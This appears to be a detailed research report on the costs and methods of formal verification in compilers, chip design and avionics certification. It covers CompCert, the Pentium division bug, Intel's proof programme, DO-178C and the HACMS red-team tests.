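Once the main proof exists, extending a compiler can take fairly little effort. Each CompCert pass needs 1,500 to 3,000 lines of specification and proof, or one to three months' work at the project's average rate in 2009. CakeML's developers designed their second back end partly for student projects, and bachelor's and master's students have contributed a verified garbage collector (which reclaims unused memory) and a verified optimisation for recursive functions.

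Adding a processor mainly affects the bottom of the chain. Kumar and colleagues, who had built only one target, expected a second to take much less effort. Tan's team later further reduced the work for each new target by defining abstract instructions shared by all processors. Each processor needs a proof that its instructions correctly carry out the abstract ones, and a general theorem extends this to whole programs. CakeML had five targets by 2019 and has six now.

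CompCert first targeted PowerPC and later added Arm, x86 and RISC-V. Its developers added 64-bit x86 and RISC-V within a few months of each other in 2017, and 64-bit Arm in 2019. These release dates don't measure the labour each port took, but they suggest an easier job than moving the seL4 kernel to 64-bit Arm, which took specialists several years. A kernel manages the processor's memory hardware directly, so a new processor can disturb its central invariants.

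### Spreading the cost over many programs

Suppose a verified compiler costs F to build and m a year to maintain, and people use it for T years to compile N programs. Let v be any extra cost that falls on each program, such as slower running. Then the cost per program is

(F + mT)/N + v.

Here F is the 6 person-years reported for CompCert by 2018, at 1,760 working hours per year, and m and v are zero for now.

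| Programs compiled | Share of the cost for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 person-years |
| 100 | 13 working days |
| 10,000 | 1 hour |
| 1,000,000 | 38 seconds |

Maintenance changes this only slightly. CompCert's total effort rose by 3 person-years between 2009 and 2018, or about a third of a person-year annually. Spread over 10,000 programs a year, that adds less than four minutes of work to each.

The cost v does not shrink as N grows. Suppose a person-year costs $200,000, so that F is $1.2 million. A company that spends $10 million a year on computing, and whose programs run 12% slower, has to buy about $1.2 million of extra computing every year, as much as the verified compiler cost to build. For a safety-critical firm that would otherwise turn optimisation off, v is negative and CompCert pays for itself sooner.

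The same reasoning applies to AI. A proof about the software that serves language models, like the one Donaldson is working on, could cover many models over many years, but a proof about one model must justify its cost before developers replace that model, which may happen within months for a frontier model.

### What later projects reused, and what they paid for again

Reuse has been greatest within each project. Other researchers extended CompCert to concurrent programs, new optimisations and proofs of how much memory a program's function calls will need. Three other verified compilers use CakeML or parts of it: PureCake for a language like Haskell, Pancake for low-level systems code and Kalas for programs that coordinate several machines. PureCake's developers had to verify the translation into CakeML's languages, but the existing proof covered the generation of machine code.

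CakeML's developers borrowed ideas from CompCert's design, including the technique of checking an unverified register allocation, but they worked in HOL4 and had to write their own proofs. They then had to redo a large part of those proofs when they replaced the slow back end. CompCert's developers replaced their register allocator in 2013 and reworked the compiler for 64-bit memory addresses in 2017. They also have to keep old proofs working as the proof assistant changes. CompCert's release notes repeatedly mention compatibility with new versions of Coq or Rocq, most recently in February 2026.

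None of this explains why GCC and LLVM remain unverified. They have far more users than CompCert, so even a very large fixed cost would be almost nothing per user.

Nobody built these compilers with proof in mind, which is one obstacle to verifying them. Tan and colleagues think verifying such a compiler would take a prohibitive amount of work. Yang and colleagues point out that many optimisations have no precise written account of when they are safe, so there is no specification to prove them against. Both compilers also keep changing to support new languages and processors, and each change could invalidate old proofs. Donaldson adds that supporting the macros, templates and build systems of real programming languages takes a great deal of tedious work, for which universities give researchers little credit.

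Most users would also gain little. Developers test the compiled version of their program, so they tend to find the compiler's mistakes along with their own. Testing the compilers themselves has also made them more reliable. Across the versions that Yang and colleagues examined, crash rates in both GCC and LLVM fell at least a thousandfold, and in 2019 one of Csmith's creators ran a million tests on LLVM overnight without finding a fault. A compiler can handle the kind of programs one tool generates and still have other bugs, but for ordinary software these compilers are probably reliable enough to make a 12% slowdown unattractive.

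Making proofs easier could narrow the speed gap, because Leroy describes CompCert's methods as textbook technology from the early 1990s, and what newer optimisations mostly lack is a proof. AI systems have become far better at writing proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) notes that a learned prover proved 19.4% of 501 CompCert theorems in 2020, and that a system built on a language model proved 48.3% of a smaller set in 2024. The paper's own system proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about concurrent programs that is much harder than CompCert. However, people had already stated those lemmas. For a new compiler, someone must first design intermediate languages that make the proofs manageable, and CakeML's team got that wrong the first time.

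## Formal verification in chip design

Compiler developers can fix a bug in the next release, but a chipmaker can't rewire processors it has already sold. Even if its engineers find the fault before launch, the company may have to pay for new masks (the templates that print a circuit onto silicon) and wait for the factory to make another batch. This gave chipmakers a reason to pay for formal verification in the 1990s, when very few software companies did.

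Circuits are also easier to reason about than most programs. A circuit with n flip-flops, each storing one bit, has at most 2ⁿ states. That number is enormous for a real chip but finite, so an algorithm can in principle settle whether two signals are ever on together. Donaldson points out that most such questions are undecidable for software with unbounded integers, memory or recursion, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case.

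Some hardware specifications are also very short. A floating-point divider must return the exact quotient, rounded to a number the format can hold. If engineers rearrange a circuit to make it faster, the old circuit can serve as the specification for the new one.

### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, traced errors in a calculation about prime numbers to the divider in Intel's Pentium processor. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed accurate division. In December it offered them to everyone and took a charge of $475 million.

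The Pentium worked out quotients in base 4, one digit at a time. Let x be the number to divide and d the divisor, both positive and scaled so that x is at most 2d/3. The remainder starts at p₀ = x. At each step the circuit picks a digit q from −2 to 2 and computes

pⱼ₊₁ = 4pⱼ − qⱼ₊₁d.

If Qⱼ = q₁/4 + … + qⱼ/4ʲ is the quotient so far, then by induction x = dQⱼ + pⱼ/4ʲ after every step. The error in the quotient is therefore pⱼ/(4ʲd), which shrinks quickly as long as the circuit chooses digits that keep the remainder pⱼ between −2d/3 and 2d/3.

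The Pentium looked up each quotient digit in a table, using the leading bits of the remainder p and the divisor d. Five entries that should have held 2 held 0. The digit 2 is correct only when 4p is at least 4d/3, so when the circuit read 0 and subtracted nothing, the new remainder was at least twice the limit of 2d/3. No later digit could bring the remainder back within the limit, because even subtracting 2d, the most the circuit could subtract, leaves 4p − 2d, which is greater than 2d/3 whenever p is greater than 2d/3.

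Intel estimated that the flawed Pentium would get about one in nine billion random divisions wrong, so ordinary testing could easily miss the fault. A proof has to show that the remainder stays within its limit for every entry in the chip's division table, so it would have failed at the five incorrect entries.

Intel's competitor AMD soon turned to proof as well. J Moore, Matt Kaufmann and AMD's Tom Lynch proved the K5 processor's division routine correct in the proof assistant ACL2, and David Russinoff later did the same for multiplication, division and square root on the K7. Intel's programme is better documented, largely because of *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009), by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues. The programme began as a one-off research project on the Pentium Pro's floating-point circuits, and proof first became part of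 product development on the Pentium 4.

The Pentium 4 team had more than 10,000 proofs by the time it sent the design for manufacture. Through this work it had found over 100 of the 7,855 logic bugs that the project recorded. The team thought that about 20 of the bugs found by proof would have escaped every other check before manufacture. One was a rounding fault in the multiplier that random inputs would trigger about once in 5 × 10²⁰ attempts.

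### How the main techniques work

Engineers usually describe a chip at register-transfer level (RTL), as a set of registers and the logic that computes their next values. A synthesis program turns the RTL into a netlist, which is a list of gates and the wires between them. Equivalence checking shows that the two descriptions behave identically. For logic without memory, it works as follows:

1. Feed the same inputs to both circuits.
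2. Connect each pair of matching outputs to an exclusive-or gate, which gives 1 when they differ.
3. Combine the results into one signal that is 1 if any pair differs.
4. Ask a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, whether any input can turn this signal on.

Equivalence checking uses a solver to search for an input on which two versions of a circuit disagree. If no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent. Otherwise the solver returns one. For circuits with memory, the tool pairs up the flip-flops in the two versions and compares the logic that feeds each pair. Equivalence checking takes little labour because nobody has to write a specification or an invariant, but it can't find a mistake that both versions share.

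Model checking deals with behaviour over time. Suppose two units share a set of wires and must never send data on it at once. The tool starts from R₀, the set of states the circuit can be in when it powers up, and repeatedly adds every state reachable in one more step:

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ Next(Rᵢ).

The circuit has finitely many states, so the set eventually stops growing. If the final set contains no state in which both units are sending, the property always holds. Otherwise, the tool can print the sequence of steps that leads to such a state.

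A circuit with only 300 flip-flops has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Model checkers therefore represent sets of states as formulas instead of listing each state. This helps a great deal, but Donaldson notes that the size of one common kind of formula can vary greatly with the order of its variables.

Theorem proving suits arithmetic because people can supply the general argument. For the Pentium's divider, a person would state the limit on the remainder and prove by induction that the quotient is accurate if the remainder stays within it. An automatic tool could then check that the table and gates keep the remainder within that limit.

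Intel relied mainly on symbolic simulation, in which a tool runs the circuit on variables instead of particular zeros and ones. An AND gate with inputs a and b produces the formula "a and b", and each output of the circuit becomes a formula covering every possible input. Kaivola and colleagues could verify the vast majority of Intel's execution units this way. Symbolic simulation worked less well for control logic, where pipelines (circuits that work on several instructions at once, each at a different stage) affect one another. People had to write invariants for that logic by hand.

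### Replacing tests with proof in the Core i7

The Core i7 has more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small internal steps that make up ordinary instructions, and its execution cluster carries out the calculations for all of them. A single instruction on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, while all the simulation Intel ran on a whole chip before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes of the chip's running time at real speed.

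Intel had previously used proof to supplement testing, but for this cluster Kaivola and colleagues made it the main method. They kept the early tests of basic functions and a moderate amount of stress testing, but dropped the most labour-intensive stage, in which engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and generate random inputs until most of those situations have occurred.

The work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people on it at any time, about the size of a normal testing team for a cluster or slightly larger. Rerunning the proofs after design changes took a fraction of the computing that simulation would have needed. The team ran some of the proofs every night and all of them every week, so new bugs rarely lasted long.

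Three bugs reached the first silicon, the fewest of any cluster on the chip. One got through because the specification wrongly left a condition open. Another was in logic that the team had not yet verified. In the third, the cluster correctly followed a protocol for working with the memory system, but the protocol was wrong. Full-chip testing caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed.

A cluster usually has a few hundred thousand lines of RTL. At 300,000 lines, Intel's 20 person-years comes to about 0.07 person-years per thousand lines, compared with more than 2 for seL4's correctness proof. But lines of RTL and C aren't equivalent, and Intel's team was building on a decade of methods and proofs from earlier processors. The comparison with testing is more informative, because the proofs replaced work that Intel would otherwise have paid for. Verification therefore added almost no overhead,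 even though it took about as much total effort as seL4's correctness proof.

That result came from favourable circumstances. Arithmetic units have short specifications and mostly self-contained pipelines, and Intel reused much of their design from one processor to the next.

### What the industry surveys show

The best long-run data on the cost of checking chips comes from surveys that Mentor Graphics, now part of Siemens, has commissioned since 2007, mostly from Wilson Research Group. In these surveys, "verification" means any check that a design does what it should, and most of it is simulation rather than proof.

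Foster, the survey's lead author, reported the earlier results in *Trends in Functional Verification* (2016) and *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (2020). The 2022 figures come from SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, and the later ones from Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) and *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The latest first-silicon result is in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). First-silicon success means that the chip could go into production without being revised and remade.

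| Year | Project time spent on verification | Peak verification engineers | Peak design engineers | First-silicon success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 46% or 49% | 4.8 | 7.8 | – |
| 2012 | 56% | 8.4 | 8.5 | – |
| 2014 | 56% or 57% | 11.0 | 10.1 | – |
| 2016 | 54% or 55% | 11.6 | 10.5 | About 30% |
| 2018 | 53% | 11.0 | 10.5 | – |
| 2020 | 56% | 11.4 | 10.3 | 32% |
| 2022 | – | About 12 | About 12 | 24% |
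| 2024 | – | – | – | 14% |
| 2026 | About half | – | – | 5% |

Where a cell has two figures, reports on the same survey disagree. SemiWiki also puts the share of project time at about 70% since 2008, which matches none of the averages. The 70% figure is an old industry saying, and Siemens' *Part 5*, on the 2012 survey, warns that no credible source supports it.

Verification's share of project time has barely changed since 2012, but its share of the labour has grown. Design engineers also do verification, which took 46% of their time in 2007 and 47% in 2020. When that time is added to the work of dedicated verification engineers, an average project had the equivalent of 8.4 people verifying and 4.2 designing in 2007, and 16.2 verifying and 5.5 designing in 2020. The totals are rough because they are based on peak team sizes, but the ratio of verification to design rose from 2 to about 3,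 mostly before 2014.

Verification effort per gate fell over the same period. Siemens reports that the number of verification engineers per project grew by 75% between 2007 and 2012, while designs grew at the rate of Moore's law. If that means doubling every two years, designs became nearly six times larger and the number of verification engineers per gate fell by about 70%. Some of the reduction came from reusing already verified blocks. Chipmakers seem to have used the productivity gains to build bigger chips rather than to spend less on verification.

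Results have worsened since 2020 despite this effort. A change in who answered the survey could explain part of the apparent decline. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) reports that recruitment moved from industry mailing lists to a commercial sample provider in 2024, which makes the fall from 24% to 14% hard to interpret. But the figure also fell before the change, from 32% to 24%, and after it, from 14% to 5%. The 2026 sample also included an especially large number of people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are probably harder to get right the first time.

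More proof would not have prevented every failure. In 2020, projects blamed the tuning of analogue circuits for 41% of remakes, according to Foster's trend report on the *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*. Proofs about digital logic do not cover that tuning. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) adds that even when every block passes its formal checks, the product can fail because of how hardware, firmware and power management interact.

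Adoption of formal tools has grown slowly. Siemens' *Part 11*, also on the 2012 survey, reports that 19% of projects used them in 2007, 29% in 2010 and about 32% in 2012. Some respondents to the first two surveys may have counted equivalence checking, so Siemens changed the question in 2012 to exclude it. By 2022, 35% of projects used property checking, in which engineers write the properties themselves, and 32% used automatic tools that check for standard problems such as deadlock. SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* attributes about half of reported formal use to these automatic tools.

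Nearly three decades after the Pentium bug, about two thirds of projects were still not proving properties of their own. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that projects using formal and other advanced methods need fewer remakes. This may be partly because better-funded and more experienced teams are more likely to use these methods.

AI has not yet produced a visible saving across the industry. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using AI for verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% call it broadly integrated into their work. Verification still took about half of project time that year.

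### Whole verified processors

Researchers have been verifying complete processors since the 1980s. Warren Hunt designed and verified the FM8501, a 16-bit microprocessor, for his doctoral thesis at the University of Texas in 1985. A 32-bit successor, the FM9001, was verified down to its netlist, and LSI Logic manufactured it in the early 1990s. In the 2000s a group at Saarland University verified the VAMP, which had floating-point units and could execute instructions out of order. Silver, the processor that CakeML's developers linked to their compiler proof in 2019, is a simple 32-bit design that runs on a reprogrammable chip.

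None of these competes with a mainstream processor from Intel, AMD or Arm. A fast modern core predicts branches, runs instructions out of order and keeps copies of memory in several caches. A proof needs invariants that relate all of these mechanisms to a simple machine that executes one instruction at a time. Intel's most automatic method worked least well on this kind of control logic.

The design also changes throughout development, and developing a new Intel processor took more than 500 engineers two to three years. The designers optimised the RTL so heavily for its expected operating conditions that Kaivola and colleagues describe it as often "almost wrong". The people writing proofs had little say in how the designers worked, whereas Hunt, and to some extent the seL4 team, could choose a design that was easy to verify.

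A chipmaker can get much of the benefit of formal verification without verifying the whole chip. It can prove that the arithmetic is correct, since rare faults there are hard to find by testing, and simulate the rest. Manufacturers can also correct some faults in modern processors by updating microcode, the small programs that implement complex instructions. The remaining faults may not cost enough to justify verifying a whole core.

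Some commercial work has gone well beyond arithmetic. *Microcode Verification* describes ACL2 proofs about the microcode of an x86 processor from Centaur Technology, and proofs that parts of the hardware match the model that the microcode proofs rely on. To the team's knowledge, this was the first work to connect the two kinds of proof on a processor of that complexity, but they had not verified the entire chip.

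### From application to silicon in five weeks

With AI agents, one person can now attempt a whole verified stack. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing five long-running Claude agents for 37 days on ordinary consumer subscriptions. They produced a compiler, a small multitasking system and a chip containing a RISC-V processor and a switching network. The agents spent most of the time on pure mathematics and built the stack in the last seven days. Hickey submitted the design on 10 August to Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many small designs on one shared chip, and later revised it.

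The agents wrote all the RTL, and no human reviewed any of the proofs. But the strength of the evidence varies widely across the stack.

| Basis | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Proved in Lean | The compiler's control constructs, the switching network's routing schedule, and the step from specification to design for some circuit blocks |
| Checked by a SAT-based tool | That the RTL of those blocks matches the proved design, and that the netlist matches the RTL |
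| Written by agents, not generated from Lean | The processor core and most of the other logic |
| Assumed | That the checking tools and cell models are right, and that the manufactured chip behaves like its netlist |

In the August submission, 288 of the 902 flip-flops belonged to blocks generated from the Lean development, and the other 614 came from RTL that agents wrote directly. The revised design has 1,468 flip-flops, and the named generated blocks still account for 288. An equivalence check on the rest shows that the gates match the RTL, but it can't show that the RTL correctly implements the RISC-V instruction set. Calling the result "a verified processor in five weeks" would therefore overstate it. No physical chip exists yet, and delivery is estimated for May 2027.

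The project still took remarkably little human labour. Hickey worked for about 37 hours during a metered period of nearly five days at the end of the project. But Hickey was unusually well prepared, having helped design the switching network around 1990 and later built a proof system as an academic. The chip is also tiny by commercial standards, with about 11,000 logic cells.

Hickey argues that proof, once an overhead, is now necessary for productivity because nobody could review AI-written work by hand at this pace. That makes sense for the parts Lean can check, but Hickey has no similar project without proofs for comparison. The project tried to measure the relative overhead of verification but withdrew the result the same day, after a second run changed the ratio by a factor of 52. One of its three runs showed the 10- to 100-fold overhead that the project had originally denied.

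## Avionics certification: the price of assurance without full proof

Aircraft makers have less choice than chipmakers about how much verification to pay for, because a passenger aircraft can't enter service until regulators approve its software. Regulators base that approval mostly on reviews and tests, so aviation offers a long record of what strong assurance costs without full proof.

### How regulators approve aircraft software

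The usual route to approval is DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued in late 2011 to replace DO-178B, from 1992. It sets objectives, and the developer must show evidence of meeting each one, but it doesn't prescribe how to write the software. The number of objectives depends on the worst effect a software failure could have.

| Level | Effect of failure | Objectives |
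|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | About 25 |
| E | None | 0 |

At Level A, 43 of the 71 objectives concern verification. Developers must maintain traceability, linking every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement. Some objectives require independence, meaning that the person who checks a piece of work can't be the person who produced it. Developers must also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure their tests exercise.

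Spoilers are panels on top of a wing that help slow an aircraft after landing. A simplified requirement is that they extend exactly when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has either armed them or selected reverse thrust. At Level A, the developer needs roughly the following evidence for this one requirement.

| Item | Evidence |
|---|---|
| High-level requirement | A review of seven points: compliance with the aircraft system's requirements, traceability to them, accuracy and consistency, compatibility with the computer, verifiability, conformance to standards, and accuracy of algorithms |
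| Low-level requirement, detailed enough to code from | A review of the same seven points, this time against the high-level requirement |
| Source code | Reviews against the low-level requirement, the software architecture and the coding rules |
| Executable code | Tests against both levels of requirement, with normal and abnormal inputs |
| The tests themselves | Reviews of test cases and results, and a measurement of structural coverage |

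Level A requires a demanding kind of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that the tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. Four tests are enough to show this for the spoilers.

| On the ground | Armed | Reverse thrust | Extend? |
|---|---|---|---|
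| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, so they show that this condition matters. The first and third rows do the same for arming, and the last two for reverse thrust. A decision with n conditions usually needs n + 1 tests of this kind, compared with 2ⁿ to test every combination. If tests based on the requirements do not exercise some of the code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code has no purpose.

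The results have been good. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports no deaths attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements in the two decades after DO-178B appeared. That record excludes errors in the requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, much as its designers had specified. It is also hard to say how much the standard contributed to the good record. DO-178C leaves much of the argument for its effectiveness implicit, so NASA researchers had to reconstruct it in a report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

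### Cost per line

According to Moy and Ledinot, verification can cost as much as seven times the rest of a project's development work. The most useful breakdown by level comes from a 2009 cost study for Europe's air traffic agency, which gives ranges based on industry experience under DO-178B. The last column converts the ranges at 220 working days a year.

| Level | Lines per person per day | Person-years per thousand lines |
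|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 0.4–1.5 |
| B | 8–20 | 0.2–0.6 |
| C | 15–40 | 0.1–0.3 |
| D | 25–64 | 0.07–0.2 |

On these figures, a line of Level A code takes five to eight times as much labour as a line of Level D code. Level A also takes about twice as much as Level B, although it has only two more objectives. Much of the difference probably comes from stricter coverage requirements and more independent checking.

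One real project fits the Level A range. Between 2013 and 2017 a Brazilian company led the development of about 170,000 lines of flight-control software, which took 270,560 hours. That is about five lines per eight-hour day, or 0.9 person-years per thousand lines. The team peaked at 55 people during verification, compared with 45 during coding. Tools generated some of the code, so the labour per handwritten line was probably higher.

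If a person-year costs $200,000, the Brazilian software cost about $180 a line. A software vendor quoted in Aviation Today's *DO-178C* puts the cost on the order of $100 a line in some cases. The two estimates are close enough to suggest a rough cost per line, but neither includes every cost of bringing a certified product to market.

### The bill for a whole aircraft

The total cost has risen because aircraft contain far more code. *AVSI's System Architecture Virtual Integration Program* (Ward, 2012) lists about 800,000 lines for the Airbus A320, 2 million for the A330 and A340, and 4 million for the Boeing 777. The trend line doubles about every four years.

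*System Architecture Virtual Integration* (Feiler, Hansson and colleagues, 2009) warned that the industry was reaching the limit of what it could afford. It projected that the next generation of aircraft would need 27 million lines of code, costing more than $10 billion, or about $370 a line. Ward's chart levels off at that size because the planners thought nobody could afford more.

The $10 billion is an estimate from COCOMO II, a standard formula for predicting effort from code size, not actual spending. In the formula, effort grows slightly faster than size. With the exponent the Brazilian team used, 1.11, doubling the code multiplies effort by 2^1.11, or about 2.2. The team's actual effort was 42% above the formula's prediction, partly because the software turned out larger than expected.

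Proving code correct would address only part of this cost. Feiler and colleagues report that developers introduce 70% of faults early in a project, but 80% of faults go undetected until integration testing or later, when fixing one costs at least 16 times as much. Ward attributes the early faults to requirements and interactions between systems. Proofs about code don't catch those faults, although writing requirements in logic may expose some mistakes sooner.

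### The $1,000-per-line rule

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven assurance levels. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code to design, build and certify a system at the second-highest level, EAL6. That level requires only a semi-formal model of the design and an informal link between the model and the code.

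They compare this with $440 a line for seL4, of which $362 went to the correct kernel and $78 to its security proofs. They expect a similar project to cost about half as much, so they quote $200 to $400 a line for verified critical code.

The comparison is probably too favourable to proof. The $1,000 includes certification, which the seL4 figure doesn't, and the rule of thumb has no supporting data. It also came from employees of General Dynamics and NICTA, which were promoting seL4 for commercial use. Proof looks worse against aviation software, since seL4 and its correctness proof took about 2.6 person-years per thousand lines, nearly three times as much as the Brazilian flight software. The seL4 team predicted that a second kernel would take 0.9, about the same as the flight software, but that prediction is untested. This comparison is also rough, because kernel code is harder to write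 than most control software.

### Using proof in place of tests

Under DO-178B, a developer who wanted to replace a test with a proof had to persuade regulators to accept an alternative method. DO-178C came with a supplement, DO-333, that sets out how proof can count as evidence. Cofer and Miller later used a flight guidance system to illustrate how theorem proving, model checking and static analysis could each meet some of the standard's objectives.

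Structural coverage makes no sense for a proof, because nobody runs the code. DO-333 replaces it with four tasks:

- Developers must prove every requirement and justify every assumption behind the proofs, such as the range of a sensor's readings.
- They have to show that the requirements specify an output for every input.
- They must show that the code contains no unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs.
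- They must look for code that serves no requirement. They do this by review, because no practical tool can find all such code without raising a great many false alarms.

Airbus had started using proof industrially well before the supplement existed. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, describe "unit proof", which has replaced some of the testing of individual C functions since 2002. An engineer writes the function's low-level requirement in logic. For the spoilers, it would be

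extend = ground ∧ (armed ∨ reverse).

Another engineer may write the C function. A tool called Caveat then tries to prove that the function meets the requirement for every input, and an engineer examines any proof that fails. Airbus used this method on parts of the software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort than unit testing, even counting the work of checking that the compiler has preserved what was proved. Much of the saving comes in maintenance, since Airbus can rerun the proofs automatically when code changes. This is the judgement of people who helped introduce the method, and public figures for the size of the saving are scarce. Unit proof still leaves a good deal of testing to do. Caveat substitutes a stand-in for each function the code calls, so it can miss errors that arise when one function relies on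 a wrong assumption about another. Airbus therefore still tests how functions work together, as well as their timing and their interaction with hardware.

Airbus also uses static analysis, in which a tool examines a program without running it. One tool calculates an upper limit on running time and another a limit on memory use. A third, Astrée, looks for errors such as division by zero by tracking the range of values each variable could have. If x lies between 0 and 10, a simple analysis puts x − x + 1 between −9 and 11. Because that range includes 0, the analysis would give a false alarm about dividing by this expression, which always equals 1. Souyris and colleagues report that Astrée can analyse 500,000 lines with almost no false alarms, but only for the family of control programs its developers tuned it for. Astrée also proves much less than functional correctness.

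The French manufacturer Dassault tried similar tools on flight-control software for its Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. Range analysis proved about 85% of a few hundred properties, and automated solvers handled the rest. Dassault couldn't calculate a saving over testing, because engineers had previously checked these properties by hand.

### CompCert and certification credit

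Airbus's unit proofs are about C code, so they don't cover mistakes the compiler makes. Souyris and colleagues therefore wanted either a verified compiler, like CompCert, or a tool that checks each compilation.

However, CompCert's correctness theorem doesn't earn certification credit by itself. The developer must also qualify the tool, which means documenting why regulators can rely on it for a particular task. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) described work to qualify CompCert for aviation as still under way, eight years after Leroy reported its proof. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (2020) describes an avionics process that includes checking that compilation preserves the meaning of the source code. The process uses unit proof for C code and keeps unit testing as a fallback.

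CompCert has since reached certified aircraft, but how much certification labour it saves is much less clear than the gain in running speed.

### HACMS: verifying the parts that matter

From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to test whether a modest amount of verified code could protect a whole vehicle. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. DARPA hired a "red team" of professional attackers and gave them the source code and design documents.

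Fisher and colleagues report that the attackers could take over the original quadcopter in flight after crashing its operator's computer. The attackers also gained enough control of the original Little Bird to crash it or send it wherever they chose.

In the first 18-month phase, researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that it was free of memory errors, that it rejected malformed or unauthenticated messages, and that a valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually take effect. The rebuilt system lacked about a fifth of the original's waypoint navigation. The red team tried for six weeks to break in remotely and failed.

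In the second phase, the team added seL4 and deliberately included an unverified camera application running on Linux. This time the attackers received full administrator control of the Linux section. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but they couldn't escape from that section or disturb the flight.

Boeing's engineers did most of the work of adapting the Little Bird, and much of its software remained unverified. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives a simplified account of the helicopter's mission computer.

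| Component | Assurance |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Proofs of functional correctness and isolation |
| Start-up program that sets permissions | Proof about a precise model, but not about its code |
| Ground communication, encryption and mission manager | Written in a language that rules out memory errors, without full correctness proofs |
| Network software | Ordinary C code, with careful engineering |
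| Camera software and Linux | No proof, but isolated by seL4 |

The researchers argued informally that these pieces made the whole system secure. They later added a formally verified component that kept the helicopter within a set area. In February 2017 the Little Bird flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

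This is good evidence that a small verified core can contain attacks on unverified code, but it doesn't prove that the helicopter was secure against every attack. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded radio jamming and direct physical attacks, and a skilled team that fails in six weeks might succeed with more time. The method also works only for properties that isolation and a few trusted components can enforce, so it wouldn't show that the flight controls flew the helicopter well.

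Potts and colleagues based their figure of $200 to $400 a line on seL4 and published it in 2014, well before the final flight, so it doesn't measure the cost of this retrofit. Proof was affordable for the Little Bird largely because engineers could leave most of its software outside the proof.

### Rules for machine-learned components

Machine learning breaks the chain of evidence that DO-178C relies on. Nobody writes a low-level requirement for each parameter in a neural network, so engineers can't trace them back to requirements. Structural coverage also loses most of its value. A network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input, so one test can exercise almost all its code and reveal very little about its behaviour.

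The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance" in place of traceability down to each line of code in a 2023 roadmap and related guidance. Developers define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and measure performance on data kept out of training. EASA also asks for human oversight and explanations that users can understand. It began with systems that assist people or work alongside them, and left more autonomous ones for later.

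SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for learned components, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They released a draft for comment in August 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes it as a process standard, so, like DO-178C, it concentrates on how developers work. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave a publication target of June 2026, while the working group's EUROCAE page had listed the end of 2026. On either date, this first standard would have taken about seven years to write.

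Test data can't easily replace proof for the most critical functions. Regulators expect catastrophic failures less than about once in a billion flight hours. If a component fails with probability p in each hour, the chance of n hours without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 0.05, which requires n to be about 3/p. If p is one in a billion, n is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation without a failure. Developers can avoid this problem by giving learned components less critical jobs or adding a conventional backup.

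### Why buyers keep paying

Certification also changes when proof is worth buying. Let U be the cost of writing the software, C the cost of the evidence that regulators would otherwise require, and P the cost of proof. If proof makes a share s of that evidence unnecessary, the total changes from

U + C to U + C + P − sC.

Proof saves money whenever P is less than sC. Airbus's unit proofs appear to have met this condition, because they replaced tests the company would have had to run anyway. A company with no such obligation saves only the cost of the testing it would have chosen to do. Fisher and colleagues think full correctness proofs may always be too expensive for businesses such as online entertainment, unless regulation, liability or insurance requires them.

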